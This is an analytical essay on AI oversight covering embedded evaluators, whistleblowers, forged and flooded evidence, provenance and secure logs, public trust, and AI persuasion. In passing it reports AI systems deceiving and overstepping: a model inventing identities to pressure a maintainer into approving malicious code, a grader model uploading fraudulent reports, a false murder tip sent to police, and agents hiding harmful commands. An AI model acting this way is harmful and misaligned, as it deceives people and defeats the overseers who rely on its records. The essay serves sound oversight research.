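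Anthropic now wants to make such access routine. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees now have workspace and tools at Anthropic much like those of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. It compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

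Government testers can have legal powers that METR lacks, but they often work by agreement too. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, which shows both the testers' skill and the hazards of realistic testing. Governments don't need permission to test models that anyone can download. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own machines and published its evaluation in September 2025. To test a model that exists only inside a company, which may be the most dangerous kind, a government needs the company's consent or a law requiring access.

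Assessors also need common methods. Google's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Three weeks later, METR published an estimate that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The results may reflect a real difference between the two companies or a difference in what was measured. Solaiman warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

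In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues at the institute AVERI proposed a common scale for audits of leading AI companies, with four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles a short outside test with limited access, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. The scale would at least let readers see what an auditor had been able to rule out. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators, but makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

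### Employees who speak up

An auditor sees what the company provides and what the auditor thinks to ask for. An employee may know that a test had a flaw, or that a manager changed a conclusion before publication, but has more to lose by speaking up. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

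California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates to whoever uses it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who believed that a risk report misled the public could have grounds to report it under the act.

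The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be covered. It applies to reports made to the authorities and to people with power inside the company, but not to the press. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover a wider range of workers, including contractors. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

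Whistleblowers cannot replace auditors. Most employees see only part of a system, some will be wrong, and few will risk their careers over ambiguous evidence. Whistleblowers are most useful when someone with access to the rest of the evidence can follow up on their reports. If an employee reported that an evaluation had left out its worst runs, METR's embedded staff could check the claim in perhaps a day, but a newspaper might never be able to confirm it.

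### What secrecy protects

Confidentiality benefits safety as well as profit. If Anthropic published details of how it doubled its pace, competitors could copy them, and every developer would have less time to make the next system safe. Publishing the instructions that help testers find a biological hazard could help someone create one. A company that expected every internal estimate to become public might also write fewer of them down, or refuse to let evaluators in at all. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

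A company can justify withholding almost anything by calling it sensitive. Nearly every fact about how fast it is progressing is useful to its rivals, and the public most needs those same facts to judge the danger. When the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, readers cannot tell whether a redaction prevents harm or protects the company's commercial interests. A third party could make that decision, or the company could agree to release the material after a fixed delay, once it had lost most of its value to competitors. But if the pace of progress has doubled, material released a year late would do little to help anyone deciding about the next model.

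Competition is a reason to keep evidence from rivals, but not necessarily from governments. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to see the full METR report. Closed sessions or a regulator bound to secrecy could give people with the power to act access to the evidence without making it public. Each additional reader would raise the risk of leaks, and officials would need enough technical skill to dispute what they were shown. Still, that risk is easier to justify than the present arrangement, in which the main outside readers are a few evaluators whom the company can ask to leave.

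## How oversight weakens when evidence is easy to fake

Evidence leaked from a company is useful only if the people who receive it can tell that it is real. Suppose an employee sends a regulator an internal document showing that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result. Ten years ago the regulator would mainly have asked whether the employee had understood the document. Now it also has to ask whether the lab wrote it, because anyone with a chatbot can within minutes produce a dozen pages of plausible test results and an email thread in which managers discuss them.

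### Where a warning can fail

A warning makes people safer only after five steps: someone observes an event and reports it, and then others check the report, judge what it means and act on it. Bad information can interfere with these steps in three ways. Forgery means inventing evidence of something that did not happen. Flooding means producing more material than overseers can examine, and all of it may be true. Deniability means being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, which is possible even without an actual fake if the audience knows fakes are common.

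Overseers already depend on records that AI systems can corrupt. The OpenAI model that tried to upload fraudulent reports was itself a grader. An agent could also hide one harmful command among millions of harmless ones without forging anything.

Reporting channels are exposed to abuse because they have to accept messages from strangers. The Philadelphia police received Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip through one such channel. OpenAI's true warning about the Medicare portal sat unread in another, though there is no sign that anyone was trying to flood that inbox.

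Checking evidence usually takes far more work than faking it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, where phone videos and social-media posts have become ordinary evidence. To authenticate one file, a party may need the original recording, the device, the platform's records, laboratory analysis and an expert witness, whereas saying that the file could be AI-generated takes no effort.

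When people cannot check evidence, they tend to judge it by its source. In March 2024 a news presenter shared a recording that he said captured Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians with his deputy chief of operations. Investigators found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the public's comments and found that people generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because the story did not fit their politics. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Many people were therefore right to distrust the recording, but their reason could equally have led them to reject a genuine one.

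Decisions are most vulnerable to faked evidence when there is a deadline. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) describe "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make irreversible choices, such as the last hours before an election. If someone released a forged document about a rival's secret progress the evening before a vote to pause AI development, the forgery would only have to go undetected until the vote.

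### A leaked document and Bayes' rule

The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate how forgery weakens real evidence. A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is hiding a dangerous system. If the lab is hiding one, a document that reveals it leaks with probability 0.5. If the lab is not, a document that seems to reveal one (a planning exercise, say, that someone has misread) leaks with probability 0.01. When a document appears, Bayes' rule gives

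P(hiding | document) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

One leak is then enough to justify an inspection. Now suppose that forgers also produce such a document a quarter of the time, whether or not the lab is hiding anything, and that the regulator cannot tell a forgery from a leak. The chance that at least one document appears is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 if the lab is guilty and 1 − 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.2575 if it is innocent. So

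P(hiding | document) = (0.1 × 0.625) / (0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.2575) ≈ 21%.

Even a genuine document is weaker evidence for a regulator now that fakes are easy to make, because a document like it used to appear for one innocent lab in a hundred and now appears for about one in four.

The same calculation explains why deniability helps a guilty lab. The regulator's belief depends on how common it thinks forgeries are, so the lab benefits from the fall to 21% even in a year when nobody forges anything. Innocent and guilty labs would both deny the charge, so the denial itself should be almost no evidence either way. Its main effect is to remind the regulator that forgeries exist.

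The target of a leak can raise the forgery rate itself. Chesney and Citron recount that during the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's team planted false documents throughout its own systems so that people would distrust whatever Russian hackers stole and published. Macron's team was defending itself against a crime, but a lab that expected a leak could use the same method to discredit documents leaked by its own employees.

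Corroboration can restore some of the lost confidence. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites Scots criminal law, which requires evidence from at least two independent sources to prove a crucial fact. If the same probabilities applied to a second source as to the first, its document would raise the regulator's belief from 21% to about 40%. A third would raise it to 61% and a fourth to 79%, which is still lower than the level a single leak produced before forgery became common. The sources must also be independent, because one person could forge all four documents.

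### What happens when politicians cry fake

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from deniability. They also noticed that this advantage grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds, because people who have learned that videos can be faked are more likely to believe a guilty person who says a real video is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults from February 2021 to November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in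 another, the politician blamed political opponents. The remaining participants saw no reply.

After a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims raised support even among supporters of the other party, and claiming the evidence was fake gained politicians more support than apologising did. When the evidence was a video, such claims raised support significantly in only one of four comparisons. A fact-check could eliminate the benefit.

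The failure of denials against video is less reassuring for AI oversight than it sounds, because most evidence about what happens inside an AI company is text, such as test logs, chat messages and risk reports. A leak would therefore usually be in the format where denial works best. The experiments also ended in November 2022, before convincing synthetic video was widely available.

It is less clear how the dividend works. The replies reduced belief that the politician had really made the remarks only in the fifth experiment, which used a more direct question. There, belief fell from 44% of participants to about 35%. In the other experiments, people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without changing their minds about the facts. A regulator with investigators and legal powers should be harder to sway than an online survey participant, but the legislators who set those powers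 answer to voters much like the participants.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from India's 2024 election. The larger harm of synthetic media is that genuine recordings become weaker evidence as fabrication gets easier, and people miss this when they measure the harm by counting fabricated clips. Synthetic audio of at least two serving politicians circulated early in that campaign, but the clip with the most political effect was a real one that someone had edited, which even a perfect detector of AI-generated video might have passed.

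### How well people and software detect fakes

Video has probably lost much of the advantage it had in 2022. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, matched to 271 real ones. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections. They called one generator's clips fake only 25% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart.

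Those clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so deepfakes may be easier to spot in real life. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judging a different set of videos caught 72% of the deepfakes. But they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. For still images, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake faces and found that untrained people often did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

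Judging by eye would help the regulator very little. Suppose the leak is a video, and the staff are as good as the volunteers in *DF26*, who accepted 76% of genuine videos and 47% of forgeries. A video that passed their inspection would raise belief to about 29%, compared with 21% without any inspection. A method that stopped 96% of forgeries and never rejected a genuine leak would bring belief back to 74%, but no one has detection that good.

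Software cannot yet reliably tell fake clips from real ones. Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detectors on their clips and measured how often each rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector scored 69.7%, and one that had scored 94.3% on an older collection fell to 49.8%. All nine had been trained on an older dataset of manipulated faces, which seems to explain much of the failure. When the researchers retrained one of the better detectors on clips from a single new generator, it scored above 93% on three of the four commercial generators. Training it on clips from another generator instead made it slightly worse overall. Detectors can probably catch up with each generation of fakes, but overseers may have to make decisions before that happens. Forged memos are even harder to detect, since they may contain only words that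 an employee could have typed.

Voluntary labels have not solved this problem, because so many makers omit them that viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterm elections that campaigns had made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, but others made deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. The researchers could count only the videos they recognised as AI-made, so the true share without a label may be higher.

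### More reports than anyone can read

Flooding does its damage even when every message is honest. Imagine an office that can examine 100 reports a month, and suppose that five of the reports it receives are genuine warnings. If 100 reports arrive, it examines all five. If AI makes reports so easy to write that 1,000 arrive, and the office picks 100 at random, the chance that it examines even one genuine warning is

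1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996) ≈ 41%.

With 10,000 reports, the chance is about 5%. The extra reports could come from an enemy of the office or from conscientious people who now ask a chatbot to write up every small worry.

A sensible office would filter the reports rather than pick some at random. A filter that discarded 90% of the irrelevant reports and kept 80% of the genuine ones would leave about 104, and the office would then almost certainly see a real warning. AI makes filtering practical at large scale, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. But the agents in those transcripts were not writing to defeat that search. Someone who floods an office on purpose can test reports against a similar filter and send only those that get through.

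Scientific publishing is already under this kind of pressure. Researchers post papers on the server arXiv before peer review, and moderators check each one briefly. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October the server limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced the limit, calls it a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). A cap on each person does little to limit the total if the number of people submitting keeps growing, and it delays a productive researcher who has three good papers ready.

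Regulators that invite public comments have a harder problem, because they have to consider what strangers send them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people in a survey did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

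In a later real-world case, in 2025, opponents of proposed rules on gas appliances used an AI-powered campaign platform to send more than 20,000 comments to the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region. The agency's board rejected the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency. Nobody knows whether the comments changed any votes. Officials may treat the number of objections as evidence of what the public wants, so if many of the names were false, the campaign forged evidence as well as flooding the agency.

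A single document can be a flood too. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far a reviewer should trust a long document after checking only part of it. Let p be the chance, before any check, that the document is reliable. An unreliable one has f false claims among its n claims, and the reviewer checks b of them at random. It passes if the reviewer happens to miss every false claim, which has probability

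q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. After a pass, the chance that the document is reliable is

P(reliable | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose a reviewer thinks a document is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, an unreliable document contains two false claims, and the reviewer can check only five claims, chosen at random. If the document has ten claims and all five checked are true, the reviewer's confidence that it is reliable rises to 82%. If it has 80 claims, an unreliable document passes the same check 88% of the time, so a pass raises confidence only to 53%. The reviewer would have to check 40 claims to get back to 80%. An author can therefore make false claims less likely to be caught by adding true ones. When researchers assembled documents from thousands of claims already labelled as supported or unsupported, the results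 closely matched the formula behind these figures.

Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and a safety case for a stronger model could easily be longer. Real reviewers can do better than the formula predicts because they know that some claims support the conclusion and others are background, but they can also do worse because they can misjudge a claim they check, which the formula doesn't account for. A regulator could reasonably limit the length of a safety case, or require the company to list the claims its conclusion depends on.

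### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Yet the mathematical community that maintains Lean, the language the proof is written in, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

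A computer could check this document, although by the standards of the previous examples it should have been almost impossible to trust. It was enormous, an AI had produced much of it, and it came from a company with a commercial interest in the result. In Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step rather than a sample, so it catches any false one. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check on another computer, and the outcome doesn't depend on Alpöge's honesty.

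Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption. This is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Independent checks also reduce the risk that a fault in one checking program lets an error through.

Some claims about AI safety could be made checkable in a similar way. A company may claim that the model it has released is the same one that an evaluator tested. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the model's weights, and an inspector with access to both files can compare the two. A claim that a model scored 3% on a test is checkable if the company keeps the model's answers, because an auditor can run the scoring program again. There are also cryptographic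 methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, with which a company could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, though for large models this costs far more than running the model. (Checks on chips and data centres matter most between rival states.)

The software that confines a model is another candidate for formal proof. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. A test environment built on such a core would be harder to escape. But a proof would have revealed the faulty configuration behind Anthropic's July incidents only if it covered the configuration as well as the software.

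The most important safety claims are hard to state exactly. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a formal statement about the billions of numbers that make up the model. An auditor's computer can confirm a test score of 3%, but not that the test was a good one or that the model performed as well as it could. Most of what a computer can check is the process by which a company reached its conclusion. Checking this is still useful, because experts could then spend their limited time on the judgements that computers cannot check.

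### Signatures, logs and reporting channels

Provenance is a record of where information came from and how it has been altered. Under C2PA, the best-known standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file and adds to the record when someone changes the file. Producing the signature requires a secret key, but others can check the signature without that key to detect tampering.

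Dashti cautions that a valid signature shows only that the record has not changed since someone signed it, not that the signer is honest, the device is trustworthy, or the event happened as the file suggests. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake video. Similarly, an AI company could sign a false safety report. The signature would prove only that the company had issued the report, which has some value because the company could not later disown it.

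Signatures are most useful to institutions that speak in public. The Content Authenticity Initiative promotes provenance technology, and its *Event Recap* reports a discussion in which experts recommended the technology for rebuilding trust in authoritative voices and stressed the need to build up good information before a crisis. If a regulator had signed all its announcements for years, people could quickly reject an unsigned order in its name to shut down a data centre.

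The same habit of distrusting unsigned documents may also hurt whistleblowers. Suppose 1,000 genuine documents and 100 forgeries are in circulation, all unsigned, so that a random one is genuine 91% of the time. If institutions then sign 900 of the genuine documents, only half of the unsigned ones are genuine. An employee who leaks a memo anonymously usually cannot sign it with the company's key, so the leak is among the unsigned documents that people distrust. It is better to compare leaks with other leaks. Hardly any genuine leak is signed, so a missing signature is no reason for suspicion. Dashti recommends much the same for evidence from war zones, where witnesses film on ordinary phones, and would treat missing credentials as neutral unless there was reason to expect them.

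Secure logs protect records from later changes. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, it cannot rewrite its history unnoticed. Public logs of a related kind already record the certificates that identify websites, so a site's owner can discover a certificate someone else obtained in its name. At an AI company, such a log could show an investigator when staff first recorded an incident like the Medicare breach. It could not reveal an incident nobody entered or make anyone read the entries. OpenAI had records of its agents' runs for weeks before its staff found the breach in them.

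Logs could also make it riskier to falsely claim that real evidence is fake. Dashti proposes that a party who offers digital evidence in court should first explain where it came from. An opponent who calls it fake would then have to give a specific reason, such as a contradiction in the file's history, and not just say that AI can fake anything, before the judges order a closer examination. The opponent would not have to prove the forgery, because the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused. Judges also should not reject an objection as too vague when the other side holds the records needed to make it precise.

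When evidence concerns an AI company, the party most likely to call it fake usually holds the original records. A regulator could therefore ask for more than Dashti asks of a defendant. If a lab claimed that a leaked log was forged, an inspector could ask to see the secure log for the same hours. A mismatch between the two logs would support the lab's claim, and a refusal to show the secure log would be a reason for suspicion.

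The remaining difficulty is authenticating a leak without exposing its sender. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a "ring signature", which proves that one member of a group signed a message but not which one. An employee could use it to show a regulator that a warning came from one of a lab's 2,000 staff. If this cut the chance of a forgery in the earlier illustration from 25% to 1%, a document would again raise the regulator's belief to about 74%. Some later versions reveal when the same person has signed twice, so an office could limit each employee to a few reports a month without learning any names.

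For this to work, every employee would need a key that outsiders recognise, and a company has little reason to set that up unless the law requires it. Anyone who steals a key can pose as an insider. The protection is also weak when only six people could have seen the document, because managers can guess who sent it even if the mathematics hides the sender's identity. A sincere insider can also misread a test result, so the regulator would still need access to the lab's records to check the claim.

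## Trust in regulators, companies and AI advisers

People may not act on a warning even when there is proof that it came from inside a lab. Most voters and judges will never read a training log, so they have to decide whose account of it to believe. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, rather than simply trust more. She distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the person who relies on someone else, from trustworthiness, which is the other party's honesty, competence and reliability. To place trust well, she argues, people need evidence they can judge.

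More trust is the wrong aim, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose companies and regulators give 100 assurances that a system is safe, and 80 are true. A public that believes 60% of them, but can't tell which are true, rejects 32 true assurances and accepts 12 false ones. If a publicity campaign raises belief to 90%, the public rejects only eight true assurances but accepts 18 false ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more of the kind that lets a dangerous system through. A public that believed 90% of the true assurances and 10% of the false ones would accept only two false ones.

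Distrusting a reliable authority and trusting an unreliable one can both be deadly. In 2013 Japan's health ministry stopped recommending the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, after reports of side effects that later reviews did not confirm. The share of girls receiving it fell from about 70% to under 1%. *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (Simms et al., 2020) estimated that the vaccinations missed by 2019 would lead to about 5,000 extra deaths. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and key officials did not know how powerful its new flight-control software had become. Two crashes killed 346 people. In AI oversight, the same mistakes would lead people to ignore true warnings from a reliable overseer and to fail to look for warning signs at an unreliable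 company.

People cannot get to know every official and engineer they depend on. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes trust in a friend from "social trust", the ability to rely on strangers because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. Uber passengers, for example, can rely on a driver they know nothing about because the app tracks them both. Schneier argues that people regularly mistake companies for friends when they are only services, and will make the same mistake with AI. A regulator needs social trust. Citizens can reasonably rely on a regulator without liking its director if the director would face serious consequences for lying.

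### A halt on secret evidence

Suppose a regulator orders all companies to stop training models above a certain size for three months. The regulator has evidence that such models can design a dangerous pathogen, but publishing the evidence would help someone make one. The companies, the data centres that serve them, the judges who hear an appeal and the politicians who fund the regulator then have to decide whether to trust it without seeing the evidence.

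A company that cares only about its own losses will comply if

t·H + e·L > C,

where t is the probability it gives to the danger being real, H is what the company itself would lose in a disaster, e is the chance that anyone enforces the order, L is the penalty and C is the cost of stopping. Say that H is $150 million, L is $200 million and C is $100 million. With high trust in the regulator, t might be 0.8 and e 0.9, so the left side is $300 million and the company stops. With low trust, t might be 0.2 and e 0.3. The left side is then $90 million, and the company keeps training.

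If only the company distrusts the regulator, t is 0.2 but e is still 0.9, and the company complies because it would lose too much by defying the regulator. So a regulator doesn't need companies to trust it as long as the judges and politicians who back it up do.

When trust is high, much of the compliance happens without enforcement. Data-centre operators cut off anyone who keeps training, because they do not want to help cause a disaster, and engineers refuse to move the work to another site. When trust is low, rivals suspect that the regulator is protecting a favourite, a senator calls for the director to resign, and the court demands that the evidence be made public. A few companies stop anyway. One may not need to trust anyone else because it has seen the same danger in its own tests.

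People may trust and obey a regulator that doesn't deserve it. If the regulator has misread a test, or wants to help a friend's company catch up, high trust means that everyone obeys a bad order and nobody discovers that it was bad. A regulator that deserves trust can give people some reason to believe so while keeping its evidence secret. It can publish how it obtained and tested the evidence, let judges and opposition politicians read it in private, and later report which of its halts turned out to be unnecessary.

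In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, 71% said it was extremely or very important that factual information explains how it was gathered, while only 21% said the same about agreeing with it. But changes in their trust in federal agencies suggest that party allegiance matters more than they admit. The share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from these agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41% (AP-NORC, 2026). The presidency changed hands in between, and the agencies changed too, so some of the shift may be a fair response to how they now behave. Even so, a regulator whose supporters and doubters swap places when the presidency changes hands would struggle to keep a halt on AI development in force.

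### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). On 13 November, a fault in the FAA's network grounded aircraft across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or hackers, but almost nobody outside the affected organisations could check.

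Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix and ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not specify what the fix was for, and that the other companies added nothing to their statements when the reporters contacted them.

US officials contradicted one another about whether AI had caused the tech and FAA outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", as Gooding (2026) reports in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. Earlier that week, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had suggested on television that AI was responsible, citing "one guy in the tech industry" whom he did not name. Tangermann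 (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, points out that this contradicted the transportation secretary, who had denied that AI caused the flight stoppage. The FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft only days before the stoppage.

There was also an indirect link to AI, which a flat denial would hide. Clayton attributed the NSA's failure to patches for a flaw that someone had found with AI, while the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, and so can the statement that no AI system took the network down, but they could give listeners opposite ideas about whether AI was involved.

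Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* reports a survey of 1,050 likely voters later that month, in which 28% thought the outages were just a coincidence, 46% thought they were part of a coordinated cyber-attack on American infrastructure, and 26% were not sure. The survey had no option for people who suspected a shared but innocent cause, such as hurried patching, so the 46% may include people who found coincidence hard to believe. There was also some reason for suspicion, because in the same week researchers uncovered a real attack through software on the websites of 178 organisations, although Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, found no evidence connecting it to the other failures.

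People were more accurate about what they could see for themselves. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), the majority was right about the recent past. By one count, the week ending 16 November had more outages than any other in the previous 12 months.

Bots spread some of the rumours, but probably did not create the distrust. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) cites an estimate by the monitoring firm PeakMetrics that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the conspiratorial posts. For one outage, PeakMetrics found that they wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the others, not a large difference. The lack of a clear explanation may have done more harm. On the second day of Microsoft's outage, when none was available, speculative posts nearly tripled, though a longer outage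 would have caused more speculation in any case.

Once people distrust officials, even a harmless announcement can alarm them. On 17 November the government tested its emergency alert system, as it had announced in September, and some people took the test as a sign of a coming catastrophe. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, quotes the political scientist Joseph Uscinski, who warns against treating viral posts as evidence of a wider change in beliefs, since most conspiracy theories "die on the vine".

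By O'Neill's standard, the public had no sound basis for either trust or distrust, because it had almost no evidence to judge by. After an air crash, investigators independent of the airline and the FAA examine the records and publish their findings. The nearest American equivalent for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, severely criticised Microsoft in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

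### What Americans think of AI

In a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found more negative than positive answers in all five. That agreement is more informative than any single percentage, because a change of wording can easily move a result by ten points. The article also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. "Somewhat concerned" can describe both people who worry about AI a lot and people who had never considered the question before the poll.

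Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI also became less favourable this year, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

These questions measure unease about the technology, not whom people would believe about it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might trust a regulator, a company that warns about its own products, or nobody. The polls suggest that a halt could be popular. But only 44% of adults place even moderate trust in federal information, so the polls do not suggest that people would accept a halt based on evidence they could not see.

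### When distrust helps

Distrust of developers can strengthen oversight, because people who believe a company's claims have no reason to pay for auditors to check them. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared many countries and found that people who trust others less want more government regulation, even where they consider the government corrupt. Distrust therefore creates demand for oversight but does not ensure its quality.

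Distrust can also improve the design of a reporting system. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report dangerous incidents, including their own mistakes. Pilots feared that the agency would punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports, and it still collects them today. The pilots' distrust was useful because they doubted one agency for a specific reason, which giving the job to another agency could remove.

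General distrust works differently because it leaves a company with nothing to gain by being honest rather than lying. If people assume that every statement about AI is self-serving, they will dismiss a company's admission that its model is dangerous as advertising, and assume that it bought any clean audit. Distrust of developers therefore helps most when people have someone else they can believe who can inspect the company, and when the company can regain trust by passing a real check. The first condition looks doubtful in the United States at present.

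### How well AI persuades

AI systems could influence whom people believe. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it a better instruction made it up to 27% more persuasive. The best instruction was to offer as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little.

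The most persuasive combination moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Nearly a third of the checkable claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with about 16% on average across the study. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more convincing. More likely, models told to produce a great many facts ran out of true ones. Participants were paid to keep talking, so the effects would probably be smaller among people without that incentive.

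People are harder to persuade in real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to ten points. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

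The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The study is strong evidence that facts can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories.

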